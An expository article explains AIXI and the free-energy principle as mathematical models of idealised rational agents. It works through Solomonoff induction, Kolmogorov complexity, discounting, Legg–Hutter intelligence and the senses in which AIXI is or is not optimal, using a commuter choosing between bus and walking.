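# AIXI and the Free-Energy Principle as Models of Rational Agents

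## Idealised agents and the concepts used to define them

AIXI and the free-energy principle are mathematical theories of how a system can learn about its surroundings and act in them. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI in 2000. It is an agent with unlimited computing power that learns about its environment by considering every one a computer program could generate, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed the free-energy principle in the mid-2000s as a theory of the brain. He and others later widened it to anything that stays distinct from its surroundings while interacting with them. According to the principle, such a thing behaves as if it were inferring the causes of its sensations. Active inference applies the same idea to choosing actions.

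Both theories describe idealised agents, whose beliefs and choices follow exact rules and who are free of many things that impair real thinking, such as tiredness, distraction and simple mistakes.

### What an idealised agent is for

Suppose a woman has just moved to a new town. Each morning she either takes the bus to work or walks, and she doesn't know yet whether the bus is any good. A mathematical model of her could serve at least three purposes. As a standard, it gives the choice that perfect reasoning would produce, and she has made a mistake if she chooses otherwise. As a description, it predicts what she will actually do, so if she does something else, the model is wrong. The modeller might also claim only that her behaviour looks as if it came from certain beliefs and preferences. A surprising choice then refutes very little, because some other set of beliefs and preferences will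 probably fit it.

A standard that no real agent can meet can still be useful, as computer chess shows. *Unbounded analysis*, an article on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, notes that Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess contained a method for playing perfectly: search the tree of all legal moves to the end. The tree is finite because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but no real computer could finish the search. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Shannon's method was still useful because it established what kind of work a chess program has to do. Edgar Allan Poe lacked this understanding in 1836, when he argued that no arrangement of gears could play chess because no move follows necessarily from the one before.

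An idealisation can leave out the thing that needed explaining. The same article describes a hypothetical person who defines the ideal chess program as the one that always picks the move with the most "ideal goodness", without saying how to calculate goodness. Nobody could turn this definition into a program, even for an infinitely fast computer, although it looks rigorous.

Descriptive models are instead tested against measurements. In *A theory of cortical responses*, Friston (2005) modelled the sensory brain as a system that infers the causes of its input, and used the model to make predictions about anatomy and physiology. One was that the brain's response to a stimulus should weaken as the stimulus becomes familiar, which an experiment could in principle contradict.

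The "as if" use is looser and covers far more. In *The Free Energy Principle*, Ramstead (2024) describes the principle as saying that things that are separate but interact will look to an outside observer as if they carried information about each other. His examples of "things" include rocks, trees and societies. He also holds that the principle is mathematics, so experiments can no more falsify it than they can falsify calculus, but they can test the particular models that researchers write down with its help.

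### Where the two models came from

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter combined sequential decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of induction to define what an agent should do when it knows neither its environment nor its goal in advance. Sequential decision theory specifies what an agent should do at each step if it already knows how likely each consequence of its actions is. Solomonoff's theory covers unknown probabilities, but only for a passive predictor whose outputs don't change what happens next. Hutter wanted a definition more than a working program, and he named the model's uncomputability as its major drawback. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), he pointed out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has stated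 precisely what those problems are. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he described his 2005 book as the culmination of a series of papers. He also distinguished his subject from psychology, since a model of human intelligence would probably be messy, but ideal rational behaviour could have a complete formal definition.

Friston first asked how the brain works out what causes its sensory input. Light reaches the eye from objects that overlap and hide one another, so the same pattern on the retina can have many causes, and the brain must infer the right one. Hermann von Helmholtz had already distinguished bare sensation from what experience adds to it. Friston restated that view in modern statistics and argued that perceiving (finding the cause of this input) and learning (finding out how causes produce inputs in general) both consist of minimising one quantity, free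 energy. The following year, Friston, James Kilner and Lee Harrison (2006) extended the principle from perception to action. By his 2010 review, Friston was presenting it as a possible common framework for several existing theories of the brain. Ramstead summarises the view from that period as the agent becoming more like the world through perception and making the world more like itself through action. During the 2010s, researchers applied the principle to immune systems, the growth of bodies and the spread of information on social networks, and it became a proposed answer to the question of what any lasting thing must look like from outside.

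### The interaction loop

The commuter acts, the world responds, and she acts again. Both theories use some form of this loop. Her action each morning is "bus" or "walk", and the response she receives is her percept. In Hutter's version, a percept consists of an observation (whether the bus was on time) and a reward, which is a number for how good the outcome was. In this example, a bus on time is worth 1, a late bus 0, and walking always 0.65, because it is dependable but slow.

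Her history is the full sequence of actions and percepts so far, such as "bus, on time, 1; bus, late, 0; walk, arrived, 0.65". A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for every possible history. "Always walk" and "take the bus until it is late once, then always walk" are both policies. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and her latest action.

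Hutter draws this loop as two computers joined by a pair of tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape and the environment writes percepts on the other. Each reads what the other writes and has a private working tape. The set-up is nearly symmetrical, except that only the environment sends rewards. Hutter's practical reason for this is that humans will eventually play the part of the environment, and they want to tell the agent what is good rather than have the agent tell them.

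The number of policies grows quickly with the number of mornings. If policies that differ only in situations the commuter could never reach count as one, she has six distinct deterministic policies over two mornings, 42 over three, and more than three million over five. The number is still finite if there are finitely many actions, percepts and mornings, so in principle one could check every policy and pick the best.

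### Reward, discounting and expected utility

To call one policy better than another, the modeller needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. Hutter's early papers add the rewards up over a fixed, finite lifetime. Over an endless future that sum may grow without limit, and then two policies can both score infinity even though one is plainly worse. Discounting is the usual repair. Each reward counts for a little less than the one before it, by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

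$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward tomorrow counts for 90% as much as the same reward today, and a reward of 1 every day forever, starting today, has a total discounted value of 10. The discount factor is an assumption about how much weight the agent gives to future rewards, and changing it can change which policy is best.

The commuter can't choose whether the bus comes, however, so she can only choose among gambles. The standard way to score a gamble is by its expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Utility here is the discounted sum of rewards. If she knew that the bus was on time nine mornings in ten, taking it would be worth 0.9 a morning, which beats walking at 0.65, but if she knew that it was on time only three mornings in ten, she should walk.

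Hutter notes that these probabilities can describe either a world that is itself random or one that follows a fixed course the agent doesn't know. The arithmetic is the same either way. So far, he adds, this is ordinary decision theory. It applies to an agent that already knows the probabilities, which the commuter doesn't.

### Bayes' rule and the mixture of hypotheses

Let her consider two hypotheses about the bus line. On the first, the line is good and a bus is on time with probability 0.9. On the second, the line is bad and the probability is 0.3. Before her first ride she gives each hypothesis a weight of one half, which is her prior. Bayes' rule tells her how to change the weights after a percept: multiply each weight by the probability which that hypothesis gave to what she saw, then rescale so that the weights add up to one. In symbols, with $w(\nu)$ for the weight of hypothesis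 $\nu$,

$$w(\nu \mid \text{percept}) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(\text{percept})}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu')\,\nu'(\text{percept})}.$$

If the first bus is late, "good" scores 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and "bad" scores 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. After rescaling so that the weights sum to 1, the weight on "good" falls from one half to one eighth. If the bus is on time instead, that weight rises from one half to three quarters.

She still needs a single probability to plan with, so she averages the hypotheses' predictions in proportion to their current weights. This average is a Bayesian mixture. Before her first ride, the mixture gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 for a bus on time. After one punctual bus it gives 0.75, and after one late bus 0.375. Because the mixture also gives probabilities for the next percept, she can use it exactly as she would use a known environment. Hutter describes replacing the unknown true distribution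 with a weighted mixture as the standard Bayesian move.

Planning with a mixture has a consequence that isn't obvious. Judged on the first morning alone, she should walk, because 0.65 beats 0.6. But a bus ride also tells her something about the line, and walking tells her nothing. Suppose she plans for two mornings with $\gamma = 0.9$. If she walks first, she is no wiser and will walk again, for a total of 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 1.235. If she takes the bus first, she can take it again after a punctual ride and walk after a late one:

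$$0.6 + 0.9\,(0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.65) = 1.239.$$

The bus is now slightly better, and over three mornings its lead is larger, at 1.83 to 1.77. The information is valuable only because she can use it on later mornings; the calculation includes no bonus for curiosity.

The method depends heavily on which hypotheses go into the mixture. A hypothesis that starts with weight zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because Bayes' rule only multiplies weights. If the bus runs late only on Mondays, she will never learn this from her two hypotheses.

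### Program length and what no program can compute

One response is to include many hypotheses and give the simpler ones more weight. Hutter traces the first idea to Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every explanation consistent with the evidence, and the second to William of Ockham, who preferred the simplest. Turning Ockham's preference into numerical weights requires a definition of simplicity.

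A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and a universal Turing machine is one that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal Turing machine print $x$ and stop. Hutter credits the idea to Andrey Kolmogorov's work in 1965, which he groups with that of Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin as the beginning of algorithmic information theory.

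The commuter could log a thousand rides, writing 1 for on time and 0 for late. If the bus was on time every other ride, a very short program, such as "print '10' five hundred times", prints the whole log. If the log looks like a thousand coin tosses, probably no program much shorter than the log can print it. This is because there are fewer than $2^{990}$ programs shorter than 990 bits but $2^{1000}$ possible logs, so fewer than one log in a thousand has a program that short.

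An object's complexity depends somewhat on the choice of universal machine. A program written for one machine will run on another if a translator is put in front of it, so the object's complexities on the two machines differ by at most the length of a translator. This difference matters little for long objects, but for short ones it can determine which of two hypotheses is simpler.

Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can return the right value of $K$ for every object, even with unlimited time and memory. Shannon's chess search, by contrast, is only slow and would finish on a big enough computer. If somebody had written a program that computed $K$, and it was 10,000 bits long, a few hundred more bits of instructions would make it go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is above a million bits. This new program would be under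 11,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. That is a contradiction, so the original program can't exist. The same argument rules out longer programs, because the million can be replaced with a larger number.

### Entropy and Kullback–Leibler divergence

Entropy measures uncertainty using probabilities rather than programs. It is the probability-weighted average of $-\log_2 p$ over the possible outcomes, where $p$ is each outcome's probability. For example, the entropy is 1 bit if a bus is as likely to be late as on time, and about 0.47 bits if it is on time nine mornings in ten.

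Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log_2(p/q)$ when outcomes follow the distribution $p$ and someone predicts them with $q$. If a bus is on time with probability 0.9 and a commuter expects 0.6, the divergence is about 0.33 bits. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and swapping them generally changes its value. If the true probability were 0.6 and the commuter expected 0.9, the divergence would be about 0.45 bits.

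## AIXI: learning any computable environment and choosing by expected reward

Neither of the commuter's two hypotheses allowed for a bus that runs late only on Mondays. AIXI avoids this kind of omission by starting with every hypothesis that a computer program can express, an idea from Solomonoff's theory of passive prediction.

### Solomonoff's predictor

Suppose the commuter works from home and only watches the bus from her window. Each day she writes 1 if the bus is on time and 0 if it is late, and she wants to know the probability that tomorrow's entry will be 1.

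Solomonoff's method starts from a random program. Imagine flipping a fair coin for every bit on the input tape of a universal Turing machine, then letting the machine run. It writes its output from left to right and never erases anything. As Hutter explains, the universal prior probability of a log $x$ is the chance that the machine's output starts with $x$. A particular program $p$ with a length of $\ell(p)$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so

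$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The asterisk means that the output starts with $x$ and may continue in any way. The sum includes only minimal programs, which would not print all of $x$ if their last bit were removed. This prevents the same program from being counted again with useless bits on the end. Given the log $x$ so far, the commuter assigns probability $M(x1)/M(x)$ to the next entry being 1.

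Suppose her log is 101010 and only two programs fit it. One is 10 bits long and prints "10" forever. The other is 14 bits long and prints 101010 and then only zeros. Their weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-14}$, a ratio of 16 to 1, so the probability that tomorrow's entry is 1 is 16/17, or about 0.94. On a real universal machine, infinitely many programs fit any log. Each still contributes to the prediction, with a weight that halves for each extra bit of length.

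The same predictor can also take the form of the Bayesian mixture from the bus example, with a far larger set of hypotheses:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

Each $\nu$ is a rule that assigns probabilities to sequences, and $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for that rule. According to *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026), $M$ and $\xi$ agree up to a multiplicative constant when the task is to predict a sequence, so researchers commonly use them interchangeably. A sum over programs can cover random events, such as a bus being late, because the input tape contains coin flips. The early flips may happen to spell out a rule such as "on time with probability 0.9", and the machine can then use the later ones as its source of chance.

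### Dominance and the bound on total error

The guarantees for this predictor all come from one inequality. For every hypothesis $\nu$ and every log $x$,

$$\xi(x) \ge 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

This property is called dominance. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the proof trivial because the left side is a sum of nonnegative terms and the right side is one of them.

If a 50-bit program computes the bus's true probabilities, the mixture gives every log at least $2^{-50}$ times its true probability. That factor is less than one in a quadrillion, but it doesn't shrink as the log grows. A predictor's log loss each day is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to what then happened. Taking logarithms of the inequality shows that the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the true probabilities by at most 50 bits, whether the log covers ten days or ten million.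 More generally, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in the class by at most that predictor's complexity in bits. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that a rival can still win on a particular sequence. For example, a machine that predicts only zeros has no loss on a sequence of zeros, while Solomonoff's predictor has some.

If the sequence involves no chance, the bound becomes a limit on the number of wrong guesses. Suppose a 50-bit program prints the whole sequence and the commuter always guesses the likelier next entry. Whenever she guesses wrong, the true entry had a probability of at most one half, so $M$ of the log falls by at least half. But the program alone contributes $2^{-50}$ to $M$, so $M$ can't fall below that, and she can guess wrong at most 50 times in an endless sequence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) derives a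 slightly weaker limit for this case, about 1.4 times the program's length, from a more general theorem.

For a sequence with real randomness, even a perfect predictor makes wrong guesses, so the natural comparison is between the predicted and the true probabilities. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* traces the first such result to Solomonoff himself, 14 years after his 1964 theory. With $\mu$ for the true distribution and $x_{<t}$ for the log before day $t$, the expected total of the squared differences is bounded:

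$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\Big[\big(\xi(0\mid x_{<t}) - \mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu) + \text{a constant}.$$

The proof starts with the mixture's expected extra log loss, which equals the expected KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, summed over all days. By dominance, that sum is at most $K(\mu)$ bits. For a yes-or-no outcome, the squared difference between two probabilities is at most $\frac{\ln 2}{2}$ times their divergence in bits, which gives the bound.

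With $K(\mu) = 50$, the right side is about 17.3, ignoring the constant. Each prediction that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total squared error, so the expected number of such predictions is at most about 1,730 over an infinite future. The theorem doesn't determine when they will occur.

Hutter gives a similar bound for the number of wrong guesses in a random sequence. If someone who knows the true probabilities makes $L$ errors in expectation, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most

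$$2\ln 2\,K(\mu) + 2\sqrt{L \ln 2\,K(\mu)}$$

more. For a 50-bit truth and 1,000 unavoidable errors, this allows about 440 extra ones, which is a lot. For a million unavoidable errors it allows about 11,800, or 1.2%. The guarantee is therefore strong for long sequences with simple rules and weak for short ones.

The theorem assumes that a program can compute $\mu$. If no program can compute the probability that the bus is on time, the predictor can still succeed in practice. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that this is possible because the mixture contains every fraction close to that probability.

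### The choice of machine

All these numbers depend on the choice of universal machine, but switching machines changes a hypothesis's complexity by at most the length of a program that translates between them. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the limit on extra log loss rises by at most 1,000 bits, and the limit on wrong guesses in a sequence without randomness rises by at most 1,000. These increases apply to the whole sequence, so the average increase per prediction falls towards zero as the sequence gets longer.

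This may be of little help to someone with only a short log. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* notes that a poor enough choice of machine can make the error bound arbitrarily large. A 1,000-bit translator raises the limit on wrong guesses so much that the guess for every entry in a two-and-a-half-year log could be wrong without exceeding it. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Hutter, also grant that the choice of machine may be a practical problem as well as a theoretical one.

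### Why the probabilities don't add up to one

Some programs print 101010 and then run forever without printing more. They count towards $M(101010)$, but not towards $M(1010100)$ or $M(1010101)$. Adding a 12-bit program of this kind to the two in the example gives weights in the ratio 16 : 1 : 4. The next entry is then 1 with probability 16/21 and 0 with probability 1/21, and the remaining 4/21 is assigned to neither. A probability assignment in which the probabilities of the next entry may sum to less than 1 is called a semimeasure.

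One could rescale the numbers to add up to one, but this would make them harder to approximate. No program computes $M$ exactly, but a program can approach it from below by running all programs in parallel and adding each one's weight once it has printed $x$, so the estimate never falls. Researchers call a quantity that can be approximated this way lower-semicomputable. Rescaling means dividing by a number that is also rising, so the rescaled estimate can rise or fall. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) reports that the rescaled prior isn't even semi-computable.

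Another possible repair, using well-behaved, fully computable probabilities from the start, fails because no predictor of that kind can dominate all the others. For any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence by always choosing the entry to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor then gives the first $n$ entries of this computable sequence a probability of at most $2^{-n}$. The right hypothesis gives them probability 1, so as $n$ grows, the predictor's probability falls below any fixed fraction of that. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states the general result that a universal element exists among the lower-semicomputable semimeasures, but that nothing a program can compute to any desired accuracy dominates all computable distributions. Solomonoff's theory therefore accepts probabilities that can sum to less than 1 in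 exchange for a predictor that covers everything computable.

### Adding actions

When the commuter goes back to riding the bus, a hypothesis must specify what would happen if she took the bus and what would happen if she walked, not just continue a log. Hutter therefore uses programs that take her actions as input and output percepts. Each program outputs the percept for a given morning after reading only the actions up to that morning, since choices she hasn't made yet can't affect what she perceives.

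She doesn't know which program is running the world, so Hutter has the agent plan with the universal distribution in place of the true one. For an agent that lives for $m$ steps, Hutter writes the action at step $k$ in a single line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\dots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

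Here $a$ stands for actions, $o$ for observations and $r$ for rewards, and "arg max" means the action with the highest value. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out.

The innermost sum is calculated for one complete history, a list of every action and percept from step 1 to step $m$. The part before step $k$ has already happened, and the rest is one of many possible futures. The sum adds the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of all programs $q$ that would print exactly these percepts in response to these actions. The total measures how plausible the history is.

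The square bracket contains the rewards of that life from now on. Past rewards are missing because no action can change them.

The alternating maxima and sums then turn these possible lives into a decision by working backward from the last step, $m$. For every situation the agent could be in at step $m$, the formula averages over the last percept for each possible action (the sum) and keeps the best action (the maximum). It does the same for step $m-1$, assuming the agent will take the best action at step $m$, and so on back to the present. The maxima and sums alternate because the agent will have seen the earlier percepts before it makes the later choices. Chess programs search a similar tree, with the opponent's best reply in place of the average.

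The formula has no separate learning step. A deterministic program either outputs what the agent has seen or doesn't, so Bayes' rule removes the programs that don't and leaves the relative weights of the rest unchanged. The formula also doesn't rescale these weights to add up to one, because dividing every option's expected reward by the same number can't change which option is best. Hutter adds that noisy environments need no special treatment because they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

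More recent work usually gives a shorter definition. In *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), AIXI is the optimal policy in the mixture environment

$$\xi(\text{percepts}\mid\text{actions}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(\text{percepts}\mid\text{actions}),$$

where every environment $\nu$ in the class has a positive prior weight $w(\nu)$. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes all the lower-semicomputable semimeasures as that class. Both versions do the same two things as Hutter's line: they predict with a universal mixture and plan as if the mixture were the true world.

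### A worked example with two worlds

Suppose only two programs fit everything the agent has seen so far. World A's program is 3 bits long and world B's is 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling to sum to 1. The agent can choose action L, which gives a reward of 0.5 in both worlds, or action R, which gives 0 in world A and 1 in world B.

If the agent chooses L at every one of its $m$ steps, it earns $0.5m$. It could instead try R once. With probability 0.2 it receives 1, knows that it is in world B, and goes on choosing R for a total of $m$. With probability 0.8 it receives nothing, knows that it is in world A, and chooses L for the remaining $m-1$ steps. The expected total is

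$$0.2\,m + 0.8 \times 0.5\,(m-1) = 0.6\,m - 0.4.$$

This is more than $0.5m$ only if $m$ is greater than 4. With three steps left, trying R is worth 1.4 and staying with L is worth 1.5. With four steps, both are worth 2, and with a hundred, trying R is worth 59.6 and staying with L is worth 50. If the agent tries R at all, it should do so at the first step, when it has the most time left to use what it learns.

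The example also shows why the order of maxima and sums matters. If an agent had to fix all its actions in advance, its expected reward would be 0.2 for each R and 0.5 for each L, so it would never choose R, however long its lifetime. R is worthwhile only because the agent can choose later actions based on what it observes.

If the agent lives forever and discounts later rewards by a factor of $\gamma$ per step, staying with L is worth $0.5/(1-\gamma)$ and trying R is worth $(0.2+0.4\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$. It tries R if $\gamma$ is above 0.75. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) calls $1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective horizon, roughly how far ahead a discounting agent plans. For $\gamma = 0.75$ that is four steps, so the discounting agent has to plan as far ahead as the finite one before it tries R.

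The threshold of 4 is $2^{5-3}$, the ratio of the two weights, and for these rewards each extra bit in world B's program doubles the lifetime at which R is worth trying. If another universal machine gave world B a program of 23 bits and left world A at 3, the agent would need to live for more than a million steps for R to be worth trying. With a shorter life it would always choose L, and since L gives the same reward in both worlds, it would never find out which one it was in. Solomonoff's predictor doesn't have this problem, because it sees the next entry in the log whatever it predicted. The choice of machine can therefore reduce an agent's reward by much more than a constant, and some choices ruin AIXI's performance altogether.

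### How far ahead the agent looks

AIXI's behavior depends on the horizon, which neither the data nor the universal prior determines. Hutter calls the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in the model.

The agent needs to look beyond the next reward. In Hutter's example, it plays a series of chess games and receives a reward only when it wins one, so an agent that maximized only the next reward would play very badly. Planning over a fixed lifetime $m$ solves this if the designer knows $m$, but often nobody does, because people tend to run a system for longer if it works well.

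Discounting by a constant factor allows an endless life but still fixes a time scale. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the effective horizon is 20 steps. In an example from *Universal Intelligence*, a reward of 0.7 then counts for about 0.42 if it is 10 steps away and just over 0.004 if it is 100 steps away. *Universal Intelligence* argues that any such limit is too short for some task, as looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

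Removing the limit can be worse, as Hutter shows with an agent that earns holidays. After $\sqrt{l}$ days of unbroken work it may take $l$ days off, and only days off bring a reward. An agent that will live for 110 days should work for 10 and rest for 100, while one that will live for 10,100 days should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. The longer the life, the longer the agent should put off its holiday, so an agent with no last day works forever and gets no reward. Better learning can't fix this, because it happens even if the agent knows the rules perfectly.

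Hutter also considered horizons that grow with the agent's age. If the weight of a reward at step $k$ falls off like a power of $k$, the agent always looks ahead in proportion to its age. He thought this fairly human, since people rarely plan further ahead than about the number of years they have already lived. In the end he favoured giving step $k$ a weight of $2^{-K(k)}$, where $K(k)$ is the complexity of the number $k$. This keeps the total finite, and the effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. He wasn't sure whether the choice of horizon was a marginal question or a central one. Genewein and colleagues still say, 23 years later, that there is no uniquely best way to trade off early and late rewards.

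### Legg–Hutter intelligence

AIXI has the highest expected reward when the universal prior supplies the probabilities. Shane Legg and Hutter turned this around and used the same expected reward to score every other agent. Their starting point was a survey of some 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, which they condensed into one sentence in *Universal Intelligence*: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The formal version is

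$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $E$ is the set of computable environments with bounded total reward, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the policy can expect in environment $\mu$.

Each environment sets the agent's goal by determining what brings a reward. In one of the paper's examples, a player guesses how many heads two coins will show and gets a reward of 1 if correct. With fair coins, always guessing one head earns 0.5 per round on average, twice as much as always guessing zero or always guessing two. If the coins are biased, another guess may be better, and an agent that counts heads will notice. The fair and biased games are separate environments in the sum, so a policy that adapts to the coins benefits from the rewards it earns in both.

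The weights are partly a mathematical necessity. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out that nobody can take a plain average over infinitely many environments with no limit on their complexity, so some have to count for more. Legg and Hutter rely on Ockham's razor to give the simpler environments more weight, because the mathematical argument doesn't show that these are the ones to favour.

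The definition also leaves out discounting. Legg and Hutter wanted one measure rather than a different one for every discount factor, so they instead required each environment's rewards to have a finite total. This excludes environments without a well-defined total. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of an environment whose rewards alternate between +1 and −1 forever, so that the running total never settles.

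To illustrate the scoring, suppose these two worlds are the only environments, each agent gets ten steps, and all rewards are divided by ten so that the total never exceeds 1.

| Policy | Reward in world A (weight 1/8) | Reward in world B (weight 1/32) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always L | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.078 |
| Always R | 0 | 1.00 | 0.031 |
| Try R once, then choose the best | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.088 |

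AIXI would follow the policy that explores, which has the highest score even though it does slightly worse in world A than always choosing L. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that AIXI also has the highest score over all computable environments. But this isn't independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent, because the measure and the agent use the same prior and the same rewards. Anyone who doubts that intelligence means expected reward under a simplicity prior has no reason to be impressed by the result.

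The score also depends on the choice of universal machine. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an earlier statement of the definition, says that this choice changes complexity only by an additive constant, so one can pick a machine and fix it. But adding 10 bits to an environment's complexity divides its weight by 1,024, so the score can change a great deal. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, discusses his own proof that the machine can be rigged in favour of any environment. The rigged machine gives that environment a very short program and all others very long ones, so success there almost entirely determines the score. Picking the universal machine with the fewest states, an idea he credits to Legg and Hutter, would rule out deliberate rigging, but it wouldn't show that the simplest machine gives the right weights.

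The score is uncomputable because it contains $K$, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* calls it unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. A practical test would have to run an agent in a large sample of simulated environments and combine the results.

### What AIXI assumes

According to Hutter, AIXI's only assumption about the environment is that it follows some computable probability distribution. This is correct, but the definition also assumes several things about the agent and its connection to the world.

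- Some program generates the environment's percepts or their probabilities. Genewein and colleagues observe that this covers every physical process if a Turing machine can simulate all of them, which is a widely accepted conjecture, though Roger Penrose, for one, has questioned it.
- Simpler environments deserve more prior weight, with simplicity measured on a universal machine that the designer has picked.
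- A reward comes with every observation, and the agent wants only to collect as much of it as possible. *Universal Intelligence* explains the choice: a goal built into the agent would limit it to that one goal, and explaining goals in words would require an agent that already understands language, which even a dog or a cat doesn't.
- The agent and the environment touch only through a fixed set of possible actions and percepts. The agent does its thinking outside the environment, which is a strange assumption for anything that runs on a physical computer.
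- The agent has unlimited time and memory. It remembers its whole history, considers infinitely many programs and searches every possible future, and no actual program can do this exactly.
- The designer has chosen a horizon or a discounting scheme. Hutter also takes the sets of actions and percepts to be finite and the rewards to be bounded, so that the averages and maxima in the formula exist.

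In exchange, AIXI does without three conditions that reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, often relies on. An environment is Markovian if the next percept depends only on the current situation and action. The bus line would be Markovian if tomorrow's punctuality depended only on today's. AIXI doesn't need this condition because it treats the whole history as its situation. No situation occurs twice, so the agent can't learn by averaging over repeated visits and has to find rules that carry over from one history to another. Hutter had in mind an agent with a video camera, whose actions and percepts are about 65,000 bits each. Even in four billion steps, such an agent would see almost none of the percepts it could receive.

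An environment is stationary if its rules stay the same over time. The commuter's bus line isn't stationary if a new timetable takes effect in March. But a single program can contain both timetables and the date of the change, so AIXI's mixture includes this environment.

In an ergodic environment, the agent can recover from any mistake because it can always return to situations it has left. A learner that relies on this can safely try everything. AIXI is also defined for environments where a single action can permanently put the rest of the environment out of reach, but its definition doesn't guarantee that it will do well there.

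## In what sense AIXI is optimal

AIXI has the highest expected reward under the universal prior because Hutter defined it that way. In his 2005 book, he also wrote that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", which is a stronger property. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes its own results on the question as "entirely negative".

Whether AIXI is optimal depends on what "optimal" means. To compare the meanings, let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let a policy's value be the expected discounted average of its future rewards, so that a value of 1 means full reward at every step. $V^\pi_\mu$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, and $V^*_\mu$ is the highest value any policy could reach in $\mu$ from the same history.

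| Notion | What a policy must do | Does AIXI do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal in the true environment | Reach $V^*_\mu$ from the first step | No, since it would have to know $\mu$ in advance |
| Bayes-optimal | Have the highest expected value under the agent's own prior | Yes, by definition |
| Pareto optimal | Leave no rival that does at least as well in every environment and better in one | Yes, but so does every other policy |
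| Self-optimising | Approach $V^*_\mu$ in every environment of a class where some policy can | Bayesian agents do in some narrower classes, but the class of all computable environments doesn't qualify |
| Asymptotically optimal | Approach $V^*_\mu$ in every computable environment | No |
| Sublinear regret | Bring the average reward lost per step, compared with the best policy, down to zero | No policy can in every computable environment |

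*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that Bayes optimality is equivalent to both maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence and "balanced Pareto optimality", which lets gains in some environments offset losses in others in proportion to the environments' prior weights.

### Learning only from the actions it takes

AIXI's best guarantee about the real world concerns prediction. While an agent follows a policy $\pi$, the value it expects from $\pi$ converges to the true value with probability 1:

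$$V^\pi_\xi - V^\pi_\mu \to 0.$$

As with Solomonoff's predictor, the guarantee holds because the mixture dominates the true environment, and the percepts that result from following $\pi$ are another sequence to predict. It doesn't extend to policies that the agent never follows.

In the earlier example with worlds A and B, an agent that discounts too steeply to try R always chooses the safe action L, and it predicts L's reward correctly. If it is in world B, R would give twice as much reward as L, but the agent will keep estimating R's value at only 0.2.

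Some mistakes are permanent, so an agent can't safely try everything once. Hutter showed this with a pair of environments. In one, taking action $\alpha$ first leads to a reward of 0 forever and taking action $\beta$ first leads to a reward of 1 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. If the agent picks $\alpha$, it is $m$ points behind the optimal policy after $m$ steps in the first environment, and if it picks $\beta$, it is $m$ points behind in the second. Tossing a coin leaves it $m/2$ points behind on average in both. More computing power or a better learning method wouldn't help, because the agent has to choose before it has perceived anything. No policy can do well in both environments, and any class that includes all computable environments includes these two, since both have very short programs.

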